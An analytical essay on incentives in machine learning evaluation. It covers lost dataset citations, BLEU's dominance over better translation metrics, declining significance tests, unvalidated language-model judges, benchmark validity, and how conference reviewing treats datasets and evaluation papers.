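A dataset can also have many users and still earn its makers few citations. For *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019), Heller, Rickman and colleagues read 500 machine learning papers from MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, published from 2014 to 2018. Of the 218 that used an existing public dataset, 47 (21.6%) referred to a dataset without formally citing it, for example by giving only its name or a web address in a footnote. In 11 of these cases, the dataset had no paper or archive entry that citation databases could index. The other 36 papers, about one in six of the 218, could have cited the dataset formally.

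Losses on this scale change the incentives, but not by much. If one citation in five went missing, the researcher in the invented example choosing between a benchmark and two method papers would need a 20% chance of the benchmark being adopted to break even, instead of 16%. The losses may have changed since 2018, and they may differ in fields where datasets usually come with an easily cited paper.

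Heller and colleagues found that papers using public datasets got about 61% more citations a year than papers using only private data (with a wide margin of error, from 28% to 110%), after allowing for whether the authors had released their code and made the paper free to read. They could not allow for how well known the authors were, so public data may not have caused the difference. In other fields, releasing data is associated with only 10% to 30% more citations. Only 15 of the 309 papers in the sample that used their own data came with a public release of it. Patient privacy is an obvious reason, along with weak rewards.

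Credit also gets lost when researchers combine or modify datasets. People who use a collection that includes an earlier dataset may cite only the collection. *A quest through interconnected datasets* (2024) describes an attempt to find out how people had labelled the data behind highly cited papers at ICASSP, a conference on speech and signal processing. The datasets were often modified or combined versions of earlier ones, and tracing them took so much work that the researchers limited the full analysis to five papers. When tracing is this hard, an author in a hurry will probably miss some of the original makers. Nobody seems to have measured how many citations are lost this way.

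Someone who improves a dataset can earn citations for the work by giving the result a new name. For example, Cohen and Marcireau count DSEC-MOT as a separate dataset, though it mainly adds multi-object tracking labels to DSEC, an earlier driving dataset. Small repairs to the original's labels or code don't earn citations this way. When Chu and colleagues tried to run their 31 benchmarks, 12 worked as supplied and another nine worked only after repairs, typically to fix clashing software versions or file paths that didn't exist. Every new user may have to make the same repairs, and someone who does so privately earns no citations and helps nobody else.

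Benchmark makers have little to gain in citations from improving or updating their code. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks with working code had more citations per day than those without public code, but no link between citations and how well written the code was or how often its makers updated it. The study covered only 31 benchmarks, so it could have missed a weak link.

Citation counts can also err in favour of dataset makers. Survey papers cite datasets without using them, and a paper that introduces both a dataset and a method may owe its citations to the method. The citation count for the ImageNet paper therefore does not distinguish people who trained on ImageNet from those who tested on it or only mentioned it.

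### Low rewards or uneven ones

The evidence that benchmarks earn few citations on average is weak. Chu and colleagues found a lower average for benchmarks, but their typical benchmark paper did about as well as other papers. If the average were low, students and large laboratories would have much the same reason to avoid benchmarks, and a little more credit for every benchmark paper would help both. It is more plausible that benchmarks earn fewer citations per month of work, but nobody has measured this. Audits and statistical studies might earn even fewer citations than benchmarks, but nobody seems to have compared them with method papers.

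There is much better evidence that the rewards for datasets and benchmarks are very uneven. Rewards for method papers are uneven too, and may have been more so in Chu and colleagues' sample, but a good benchmark often takes longer to make, so a researcher gets fewer attempts. If one benchmark in ten attracts many users, a student who makes one has a 90% chance of failure, while a laboratory that makes 20 has a 12% chance that all of them fail, assuming their chances are independent. Koch told AIhub that the leading institutions' usage mostly comes from one or two datasets each. We would expect this if laboratories could make many datasets and let most of them fail, but also if they could pay for better datasets.

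A large laboratory probably has a better chance with each attempt, too. Chu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.73) between a benchmark's citations and the h-index of its most prominent author. (A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of her papers have at least 40 citations each.) Famous researchers may attract users through their reputation, or they may make better benchmarks. Either way, an unknown student's odds are probably worse than average.

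It is also hard to predict which datasets will be widely used. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers in a field that studies data on how people learn. Two datasets that had won a prize from the educational data mining community had six uses each, while another prize-winner had only one. Students can't be expected to predict which datasets others will use if experts can't do so reliably.

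Some of this unevenness is useful because benchmarks only work if many groups share them, so equal citations for all datasets would be a bad goal. But extra citations for the most successful benchmarks would do little for a student who builds a dataset. A grant or salary that doesn't depend on how many people use her dataset would help her more. Large laboratories need such help less because they can bear the risk that few people will use their datasets.

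Koch and colleagues recommend funding people at poorer institutions to make high-quality datasets. They welcome the NeurIPS datasets track but warn that rewarding people for making datasets may not be enough to spread use across more of them.

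## Why better metrics and statistics are proposed but seldom adopted

Researchers concentrate on a few datasets for each task, and machine translation researchers have concentrated even more heavily on one metric. BLEU, which IBM proposed in 2001, appeared in almost every translation paper of the 2010s, while researchers proposed more than a hundred alternatives. A field can lack good metrics because nobody invents them, because nobody checks whether they work, or because nobody uses them. Translation is the best field for telling these causes apart because there is evidence on all three.

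### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU compares a program's translation with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. Suppose the reference is "the patient did not take the drug" and the program writes "the patient did take the drug". Simplified to single words and pairs of words, the calculation goes like this:

1. All 6 of the program's words appear in the reference, which gives 6/6 = 1.
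2. Of its 5 pairs of neighbouring words, 4 appear in the reference ("did take" does not), which gives 4/5 = 0.8.
3. The geometric mean of the two fractions is √(1 × 0.8) = 0.89.
4. The program wrote 6 words and the reference has 7, so a penalty for short translations multiplies the result by e^(1 − 7/6) = 0.85. The score is 0.76, which papers usually write as 76.

A second program writes "the patient never took the medicine". Only 3 of its 6 words and 1 of its 5 pairs match, so it scores 27, even though its translation is correct and the other reverses the meaning. The full metric also counts runs of three and four words, and it adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing. Over thousands of sentences, many such errors cancel out, so BLEU can still separate good systems from bad ones, but the errors don't cancel if one system paraphrases more than the other.

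### 769 papers and 108 rivals

Marie, Fujita and Rubino annotated 769 papers by hand for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021). Each paper compared at least two translation systems and appeared at a leading language-research conference between 2010 and 2020. BLEU was used in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used it with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the latter share was 82.1%.

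Over the same decade researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they presented as better than BLEU. Apart from the papers that proposed them, 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences. Only two, RIBES and chrF, turned up in more than two papers. (chrF works much like BLEU but compares runs of characters instead of words.)

Most of the 108 metrics were entries in an annual contest, and their makers may not have expected wide use. A field also needs only a few good metrics, so a high failure rate is not a problem in itself. It is more worrying that no rival to BLEU had come into wide use by 2020, because the choice of metric can change which system ranks first. In a 2020 contest for Japanese-to-English translation, a system called NiuTrans beat one from Tohoku University and its partners by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant lead. The two were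 nearly tied on chrF, and human judges ranked the Tohoku system first. By the field's usual standards, an author could have published NiuTrans's BLEU lead as a clear improvement.

### The annual test of metrics

Translation researchers do check their metrics. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has run a task comparing metrics with human assessments since 2008, according to *Remedy* (2025), which proposes a metric of its own. The organisers take translations from the systems in WMT's main contest and have people rate them. Teams then score the same translations with their metrics, and the organisers measure how well the scores agree with the ratings. They measure agreement for whole systems, by checking whether a metric gives the better of two systems the higher score, and for single segments (sentences or short passages).

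The most careful ratings come from professional translators, who mark every error. In the usual scheme, a translation loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The translation that dropped "not" would probably lose 5 points, and the one with "medicine" would lose none.

The organisers, Freitag, Rei and colleagues, put "Stop Using BLEU" in the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*. They recommended neural metrics, which are neural networks that usually learn from past human ratings. The best known is COMET. On three language pairs from the following year's task, COMET's scores for whole systems correlated at 0.92 with the professional ratings, and BLEU's at 0.43, according to *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024).

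*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 scoring systems on 16 language pairs. Large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems. On single segments, chrF and two other older metrics beat both the language models and the trained metrics that had done well in recent years. The organisers call this surprising and have not fully explained it.

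Another weakness of neural metrics is that developers now build them into translation systems, which can produce many candidate translations and keep the one a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour such systems, and WMT bases its official ranking on human ratings. An author could therefore reasonably be unsure which new metric to trust, but reporting several metrics is a better response to that than reporting only BLEU.

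### What has changed since 2020

Newer metrics have gained users slowly. Cavalin and colleagues reviewed 345 translation papers published at two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them (98.8%), COMET in 36 and chrF in 30. Neural metrics together appeared in less than a quarter of the papers.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a survey with later data, used language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Among the translation papers, COMET has been the second most common metric every year since 2022. BLEU still came first, and 81.5% of all the translation papers reported it. The earlier survey's figure was 98.8%, but the two surveys selected their papers differently, so much of the apparent decline may not be real.

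### The same habit in other tasks

Reliance on a single metric is common outside translation too. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined the metrics for 2,298 benchmark datasets on the Papers with Code website. The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, listed for 38% of the datasets, and it was the only metric for 83.1% of those.

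Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If 95% of a hospital's X-rays show healthy lungs, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on healthy and on sick patients, gives this program 50%, no better than guessing. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, gives it 0. Both metrics need only the counts of right and wrong answers in each class, so they take no extra computing. Blagec and colleagues found neither metric used on any of the 2,298 datasets.

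These counts probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. People who entered results on Papers with Code may have left out secondary metrics that the papers reported, and accuracy is a sensible choice when the classes are about equally common. But missing records are unlikely to explain zero uses in 2,298 datasets.

### What switching costs an author

Consider an author who is thinking of replacing the standard metric with a better one. She comes out ahead only if

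g > k + c + pL.

Here g is what the researcher herself gains from the better metric, k is the effort of computing it for the older systems she compares with, and c is what she loses because readers can no longer compare her score with published ones. The last term, pL, is the probability p that a reviewer's objection gets the paper rejected, times the loss L if it does. The benefit to everyone else, G, does not appear. The field as a whole would benefit from her switching whenever g + G is greater than k + c + pL.

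As a hypothetical example, suppose she compares her system with four older ones. She can copy their published BLEU scores, but to apply the new metric she has to rerun each system, which takes a week each, so k is 4 weeks. Let c be 1 week, and suppose the new metric also brings a 10% chance of a rejection that would set her back 10 weeks, which adds an expected 1 week. The total is 6 weeks. If the better metric is worth only 1 week to her, she stays with BLEU, even if a clearer result would save 100 later researchers half a week each.

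The time she loses by switching falls as other people switch. If a share s of earlier papers already reports the new metric, she loses roughly 6(1 − s) weeks, and switching is worthwhile only once s is above five sixths. Everyone can therefore agree that the new metric is better while each waits for the others to switch.

She could remove c and most of the reviewing risk by reporting both metrics. But k would still be 4 weeks, and the second metric might contradict the first, as chrF did for NiuTrans. WMT's organisers have almost none of these problems because they already hold every system's translations. That may be why new metrics do well at WMT but are rarely used elsewhere. If researchers routinely published their systems' outputs, k would drop from weeks to minutes for everyone else.

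The history of SacreBLEU fits this account. Preparing the text differently, for instance by lowercasing it or splitting off punctuation, can change a BLEU score. Marie and colleagues got scores from 25.5 to 27.8 for the same translations, a range about twice as wide as NiuTrans's lead. SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, standardizes the preparation. It takes little effort to run and still produces a BLEU score. Cavalin and colleagues found that 183 of the 341 papers that used BLEU between 2020 and 2023 referred to SacreBLEU, about five times as many as used COMET.

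Cavalin and colleagues' own proposal will be a harder test. They found that averaging BLEU sentence by sentence, instead of pooling the matches, raised its correlation with the professional ratings from 0.43 to 0.78. The change needs no extra computation, but the new scores can't be compared with published ones, so the inequality predicts that adoption will be slow.

Another explanation is that neural metrics cover only about a hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. That is a good reason to use BLEU for the rest, but most papers translate to or from English and many study well-covered languages. Habit is harder to rule out. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers on text generation from 2023. Authors gave no reason for 76.9% of their uses of a metric, said they were following earlier work for another 10.3%,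 and cited agreement with human judgement for only five of more than 600 uses. These data don't show whether authors weighed the choice carefully or never thought about it. Marie and colleagues also quote a reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper without BLEU, which is direct but anecdotal evidence of pressure from reviewers.

### How translation papers lost their significance tests

Statistical testing became less common in machine translation research. In Marie and colleagues' survey, the share of papers that tested whether a difference in scores could be due to chance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. The usual test draws many new test sets at random from the sentences in the original one and counts how often the leading system still leads. Free software for it was available throughout, so researchers did not have to develop their own.

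Copying scores from earlier papers is one likely reason that fewer machine translation papers test for statistical significance. Hardly any papers compared their results with copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. The test needs both systems' translations, and authors who copy a score instead of rerunning the other system usually don't have its translations. Neural networks also became the main approach to translation in these years, which made systems more expensive to retrain and may have produced gains so large that testing seemed pointless.

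In 2019 and 2020, 17.4% of the papers took all five shortcuts: they relied on BLEU alone, copied at least some scores, did no significance test, did not use SacreBLEU, and compared systems that had used different data.

### Why language-model judges spread so fast

Researchers do change how they evaluate when the change suits them. Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers on text generation. The share using a language-model judge, which is a model prompted to grade another system's output, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

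Every term in the inequality favours judges. They replace human raters, whom the author would have to recruit, train and pay, so k may even be negative. The systems she compares against are often general language models she can run herself. Most authors also kept the old metrics and added the judge's grades, so their results stayed comparable and reviewers had little to object to.

Translation was the exception. Translation papers hardly used judges until 2025, though WMT's results suggest that judges are good at ranking translation systems. The field already had well-established metrics, and only 26% of its papers had human evaluations that a judge could replace. The inequality would predict this, although judges are also more useful in tasks such as dialogue, where there is no single right answer to compare with.

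Researchers adopted automated judges faster than they validated them. Only 16% of the papers from 2025 reported checking a judge against human ratings. Where Yang and colleagues could compare the two, judges agreed with people fairly well on overall quality but poorly on narrower criteria such as fluency. To check a judge, researchers need the human ratings that it was supposed to spare them from collecting.

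The human ratings also have problems. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied papers on generating longer texts. Its counts imply that the share with a human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Of 284 papers read closely, only about half gave the raters' guidelines or justified the qualities being rated. Authors very rarely reported statistical confidence or calculated in advance how many ratings they needed. Agreement with ratings like these is therefore not a very demanding test of a judge.

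### Error bars and validity in language-model benchmarks

Statistical comparisons are uncommon even in papers that introduce benchmarks, whose purpose is measurement. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 mostly recent papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

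Difficulty cannot explain much of why better statistics are seldom adopted, since a basic error bar for accuracy needs only the score and the number of questions. GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, came out in 2021 with averages over several runs and their standard deviations. But a benchmark maker may have a reason to leave error bars out, because without them a small benchmark looks as informative as a larger one. Suppose two models score 70% and 75% on 200 questions. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points, which is too large to reliably tell the models apart. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 640 questions.

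Some evidence of construct validity was more common, appearing in 53.4% of the articles, but Bean and colleagues counted even an author's suggestion that the design reflected what users want. Although 78.2% of the articles defined the ability being tested, almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Taking questions from a convenient source can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

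These percentages are approximate. Two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The figure for statistical tests is low enough that modest errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

Researchers can test a benchmark's validity after it is published by checking what its scores correlate with. Scores should track other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply track tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that many AI safety benchmarks fail the second requirement, because their scores rise strongly with general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. These checks mainly need published scores,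 so people other than the benchmark's makers can run them. But in Bean and colleagues' sample, only 35.2% of makers had compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities.

### Invention, validation or adoption

Researchers already invent plenty of metrics. Besides the 108 translation metrics, Schmidtová and colleagues found 76 new metrics in the 110 papers they reviewed from a single year. Their creators named only eight of these and proposed them for future use, which suggests that most were built for one paper and then dropped.

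In machine translation, the main problem is that researchers don't adopt the better evaluation methods they already have. WMT has run careful comparisons of metrics for well over a decade, yet most authors still use BLEU, which it told them to abandon. Statistical tests are the clearest case, because the methods are old and the software is free, yet translation researchers used them less in 2020 than in 2011.

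Validation is also scarce outside translation. In 2020, Blagec and colleagues knew of no large study that had compared language metrics across many tasks. Since then, the use of language models as judges has grown much faster than the work of validating them. Faster adoption of new evaluation methods in these areas would do harm if researchers adopted poor ones.

The field already has plenty of proposed metrics. Funding comparisons like WMT's for other tasks would help more than rewarding people for proposing new metrics. So would requiring authors to release their systems' outputs, which would make it easier to switch metrics.

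## How peer reviewers judge datasets, metrics and evaluation studies

Reviewers can press a translation researcher to report BLEU, and they also influence which evaluation papers a conference publishes. A researcher might collect new human ratings, check a popular translation metric against them and find that it often ranks systems in the wrong order. Her paper would contain no new method and no state-of-the-art score. Whether it is accepted would depend on who reviews it, what those reviewers count as original, and how an area chair interprets their scores.

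### "Not novel" and "not state of the art"

ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by the main conferences in language research, gives reviewers a list of common objections with reasons to think twice about each. Several of these objections could lead to the rejection of a paper that tests an old metric. A reviewer might call the paper "not novel", but ACL Rolling Review counts reproductions and analyses as legitimate contributions. Another might object that it doesn't beat the state of the art, but the list describes doing so as "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". The list also defends negative results and findings that seem obvious only in hindsight. The same guidelines include the example of a reviewer who complained that a paper presenting a new collection of texts "contains little scientific contribution".

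In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020), Rogers and Augenstein argued, without measuring it, that such objections come from a badly defined task. Conferences ask reviewers to compare different kinds of papers, such as a dataset and a new model, without explaining how. Reviewers then fall back on shortcuts such as looking for a top score, because a missing one is easy to spot.

In 2023, the organisers of ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, let authors flag problems with their reviews. Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) report in *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* that the most common complaint was about shortcuts such as "not novel", "too simple" or "not SOTA", which authors flagged in 678 reviews (5.4% of the total). Authors also flagged 152 reviews (1.2%) for not matching the type of contribution. Authors complain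 most about low scores, so some of these reviews were probably fair. Because the counts cover every kind of paper, they don't show whether evaluation papers attract these objections more often than others.

Three broader studies suggest why reviewers might look for a new method and a high score. In *Winner's Curse?*, a short position paper based on examples, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) described cases in which researchers had missed simple improvements or explanations because they hadn't tuned or analysed their systems carefully. They thought the field's incentives favoured beating earlier methods over this kind of rigour.

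Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) and recorded which qualities those papers presented as strengths. Performance was the most common, and novelty ranked near the top. Koch and Peterson used interviews and computational analyses to write a history of the field, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). They argue, much as Koch told AIhub, that benchmark scores became the field's quick way to agree on progress. If so, a reviewer who asks for a top score may be applying the field's main standard in good faith.

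None of the three studies compared accepted papers with rejected ones. Birhane's team chose papers that had already succeeded, so their results show what authors thought would impress readers, which isn't necessarily what reviewers required.

### What conferences ask reviewers to reward

*Guidelines for Writing a Good NIPS Paper* (2006), an informal NeurIPS essay that was never official policy, describes a good paper mainly in terms of methods. The first of its five criteria for machine learning papers is "novelty of algorithm". A new problem also counts, but the example given is a paper that also proposes an algorithm for the problem. An algorithm should improve on the best existing one in some respect, such as accuracy, speed or ease of use. None of the five criteria mentions a new dataset or metric, although the advice for application papers allows careful comparisons of existing approaches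 even without an improvement in performance.

NeurIPS's reviewer instructions left room for evaluation work well before its datasets track opened in 2021. In 2013, NeurIPS told reviewers that it preferred solid papers exploring new territory to incremental advances in the state of the art. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2019) repeat this preference. Their examples of worthwhile contributions include a new framework for measuring the fairness of algorithms and a demonstration that an existing definition of fairness misses something important. The guidelines therefore gave main-track reviewers in 2019 no grounds for dismissing a study of a metric. If reviewers did so anyway, rewriting the criteria may not be enough to stop them.

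NeurIPS (2026) goes further, telling main-track reviewers that originality can come from a new metric or from new insight gained by evaluating existing methods. For the separate evaluations track, it explains how to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality for eight types of contribution. The table compares what can count as original.

| NeurIPS criteria | What can count as original | Must it beat earlier results? |
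|---|---|---|
| 2006 essay | A new algorithm, derivation, application or problem | A new algorithm should, in at least one respect |
| 2026 main track | New tasks, metrics or methods, or insight from evaluating existing methods | Not necessarily |
| 2026 evaluations track: benchmarks | New task design or set-up, or analysis that reveals something about existing benchmarks | No |
| 2026 evaluations track: metrics and methodology | New metrics, or evidence that different evaluation assumptions lead to different conclusions | No |
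| 2026 evaluations track: replications and audits of evaluations | New insights, newly exposed failures or limits of established practice | Not mentioned |

The researcher first has to decide where to send her paper. NeurIPS (2026) gives examples. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper with a new definition of fairness and an accompanying algorithm, would belong in the evaluations track because the definition is its main contribution. A paper arguing that poor benchmarks are holding back machine learning on graphs would go to the position paper track. Authors can't submit the same work to two tracks, and those in the main track can't change their contribution type after submission. Her study of a translation metric fits the evaluations track fairly clearly, but an author who also proposes a method faces a harder choice.

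Reviewers in that track would judge the quality of her paper by its statistical soundness and validity, and its significance by whether applying her work to existing benchmarks changes the conclusions. Her paper does well on significance because she found that the metric produces wrong rankings.

Suppose a researcher tests a metric and finds that it ranks systems correctly. The same work could have changed conclusions if the metric had failed, but this result changes none and exposes no failure. A reviewer could still count the confirmation as an insight, but the criteria do little to encourage that. The main track's category for negative results doesn't cover it either, because a confirmation isn't negative and results in that category must contradict a widely held belief. Yet validated metrics are in short supply. If researchers can publish only the failures, readers can't tell which of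 the other metrics passed a test and which were never tested. Results-blind review, in which reviewers assess a study's design before seeing its results, would avoid the problem.

NeurIPS tells reviewers that a dataset isn't enough on its own. Authors must also explain which claims about AI systems it can support and under what assumptions, and supply a machine-readable description that covers known biases and intended uses. Reviewers should normally reject evaluation tools submitted without working code. These rules should make datasets and tools more useful, and many of them address faults that Bean's and Chu's teams found in published benchmarks. But they also create more work for authors, which makes method papers relatively more attractive.

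Like NeurIPS, the computer vision conference ECCV varied its criteria by contribution type in 2026. The default for papers that didn't fit another type was "Algorithms / General".

Written criteria only matter if reviewers use them. In ACL's 2023 exit survey, 13.4% of reviewers who responded said they would probably never have time for training in any format. ACL Rolling Review has started to automate some of the checking with an assistant that looks for 10 of the 17 objections on the list, including "not novel" and "not SOTA" (*Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*, 2026).

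### Matching reviewers to contribution types at ACL 2023

Anna Rogers wrote about reviewers' shortcuts in 2020, and as a program chair of ACL 2023, she and her colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They suspected that some reviews were lukewarm because the reviewers knew the topic but had no interest in that kind of work. In an earlier survey they cite, 54% of reviewers recalled being given papers in the right area whose subject didn't interest them.

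Authors therefore stated their paper's topic, its type of contribution and any language it studied other than English. Reviewers stated which topics, types and languages they were willing to review. A program assigned reviewers to maximize matches on all three. It used similarity to a reviewer's past papers only as a last resort, partly because a quarter of reviewers said their online publication records were unreliable. Area chairs could see the reasons for each match and got an alert when the paper's contribution type wasn't among a reviewer's interests.

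About 85% of reviews came from someone interested in the paper's type of contribution. According to a summary by ACL (2023), these reviewers edited their reviews or posted in discussions more often.

The table gives acceptance rates for the 3,847 papers that were submitted directly to the conference and received a decision. Authors could choose more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

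| Contribution type | Share of papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction studies | 2.08% | 66.25% |
| Theory | 3.80% | 56.85% |
| Software and pre-trained models | 12.14% | 56.75% |
| Position papers | 2.57% | 53.54% |
| Interpretability | 25.29% | 51.80% |
| Data resources | 19.00% | 49.25% |
| Data analysis | 10.48% | 48.14% |
| Engineering experiments (mostly new methods) | 61.50% | 46.66% |
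| Surveys | 1.64% | 44.44% |
| All papers | | 46.92% |

Papers offering data resources did slightly better than engineering papers, but Rogers and colleagues found that this contribution type had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Reproductions did much better, and that difference was significant. The result is based on only about 80 papers, so the margin of error runs from roughly 56% to 77%, but that whole range is well above average.

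These rates include Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that don't get a place at the main conference. There is no sign that evaluation papers ended up there more often than others. The track for resources and evaluation placed 28% of its papers in the main conference, compared with about 24% for all tracks together. Resource papers also didn't need their own track to get accepted, since their acceptance rate was about 48% inside it and 49% outside.

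The results count against the simple claim that reviewers reject anything without a new method. But the chairs had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the outcome was due to matching. Matching could also have made reviewers too generous, because people who like building datasets may be easier to please rather than better at judging them.

The chairs' list had no type for metrics or evaluation methods, which is a more serious gap for evaluation methodology. The researcher checking a translation metric would have had to call her work data analysis or something similar, and the chairs' figures don't show how such papers did. ACL Rolling Review's list for authors has the same gap.

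Acceptance rates can also hide bias. Researchers who expect reviewers to be hostile to reproductions may submit only their strongest ones, which would then have a high acceptance rate even if reviewers were somewhat unfair. Still, ACL conference reviewers accepted two thirds of the very few reproductions submitted, so their actual decisions can't have been much of a deterrent. Researchers may have avoided this work because they expected worse treatment than they would have received, or too little credit after publication.

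### From scores to decisions

An audit can be careful and useful but unexciting. The ACL 2023 chairs replaced the usual overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement, hoping to publish every sound paper somewhere and keep the main conference for the most exciting ones. This should help such an audit get published, though probably in Findings rather than the main conference.

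Reviewers' soundness scores weren't much more reliable than their excitement scores. When the chairs sorted the scores into positive and negative, raw agreement between reviewers was higher for soundness (54%) than for excitement (44%). But most papers count as sound, so reviewers would often agree on soundness by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was about 0.22 for soundness and 0.23 for excitement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

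With scores this noisy, area chairs have a lot of influence. At ACL 2023, the recommendations of area chairs, and especially of the senior area chairs who applied the acceptance quotas, predicted the final decision much better than reviewers' scores did. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) therefore matter for evaluation papers. They ask area chairs to catch objections such as "this is a resource paper" and have reviewers fix them. They also point out that a high-quality resource for a language that lacks one can deserve a place at the main conference even if it doesn't sound novel or exciting.

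The role of area chairs may also explain why papers with equal scores can receive different decisions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 papers submitted between 2021 and 2026 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes scores for both rejected and accepted papers. Xu and colleagues sorted the papers into topics and compared acceptance rates among papers with nearly the same average score.

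Among papers with an average score of about 5 out of 10, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five topics with the best odds and 6.6% in the five with the worst. But this comparison picks the extremes out of 55 topics. It also pools all six years, and the score needed for acceptance fell between 2024 and 2026. A fashionable topic with most of its papers in 2026 would look easier to publish in for that reason alone.

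In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points. If each topic had 50 to 100 such papers and even odds of acceptance, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 5 to 7 points, so much of this could be noise. A test of all topics together, adjusted for each paper's score and year, provides better evidence. The test statistic was 180, compared with about 146 expected if topic made no difference, and a value that high would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Topic probably affects decisions, but the typical effect may be small.

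Xu and colleagues don't call the differences unfair, because reviewers in one area may score more harshly than in another, and a good area chair would correct for that. Such a correction could help an audit that reviewers undervalued, or hurt it if the area chair shares the reviewers' preference for new methods. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because ICLR doesn't record how area chairs adjust for topic. Xu and colleagues want conferences to publish acceptance rates by area and score, which would at least show whether evaluation papers need higher scores than others to be accepted.

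### Datasets and benchmarks at ICLR

Submissions to ICLR's area for datasets and benchmarks grew by a factor of 5.6 from 2024 to 2026, while submissions to the whole conference grew by a factor of about 2.6. The area's acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues report how much the acceptance rate for datasets and benchmarks fell but not the rate itself, so we can't tell whether it was above or below the conference average of 28.5% in 2026. The fall was not unusual, because ICLR's average also fell by roughly 2.5 points, from about 31% in 2024. The rate for datasets and benchmarks fell about one point more. If the area started near the average, ICLR accepted almost five times as many datasets and benchmarks papers in 2026 as in 2024.

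The closest figure to an acceptance rate for an evaluation topic is the one for papers on using language models as judges. ICLR accepted 41.7% of them in 2025, when the average was 32.2%, and 29.1% in 2026. The 2025 figure comes from only 72 papers, and some papers on the topic probably present a new judge as a method. Even so, nothing here suggests that reviewers disfavor new benchmarks or fashionable evaluation techniques. The figures are much weaker evidence about audits and statistical studies, whose acceptance rates could be low but hidden in the average for a larger area.

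### Weak papers or unsympathetic reviewers

Reviewers may also reject evaluation papers for being weak. Bean's and Chu's teams found that even published benchmarks often lack statistical tests or code that runs as supplied. Evaluation researchers want reviewers to reject benchmarks for such faults, so a low acceptance rate alone would not show bias.

If fast-growing areas attract many weak papers, their acceptance rates should fall the most. In the ICLR data, Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between an area's growth and the change in its acceptance rate (−0.05). But they had at most 21 areas to compare, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and no direct measure of quality. Growth can also bring in good researchers, which would hide the effect of the weaker papers.

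A better test would have experts rate the soundness of accepted and rejected papers without knowing the decisions. If rejected evaluation papers were as sound as accepted method papers, poor quality could not explain the rejections. Nobody seems to have done this for evaluation research.

A submission may be poor partly because careful checking is hard to see and so gets little credit. Reviewers may be right to reject such a paper, even though better rewards for careful checking would have led to a better one. Requirements for documentation and working code help because reviewers can verify that they are met, but it is much harder to verify that a test measures what its makers say it does.

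### Can reviewers overvalue benchmarks and undervalue evaluation?

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), published at ICML, argues that reviewers put too much weight on benchmark scores and treat large models and elaborate experiments as signs of depth. These preferences favour laboratories with more computing power and staff. A small experiment that isolates why a method works can look unimpressive beside a large system with a slightly higher score.

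Diaz-Rodriguez recommends that researchers start with an idea, work out what it predicts about real models, and test that prediction experimentally. For example, in theory, extremely wide neural networks train almost like a much simpler, linear model. If this applies to real networks, their predictions should closely match the linear model's early in training, and the match should be closer for wider networks. Researchers can check this without setting a record on any benchmark. He relies on argument and examples like this one, which don't establish how often reviewers reject such work.

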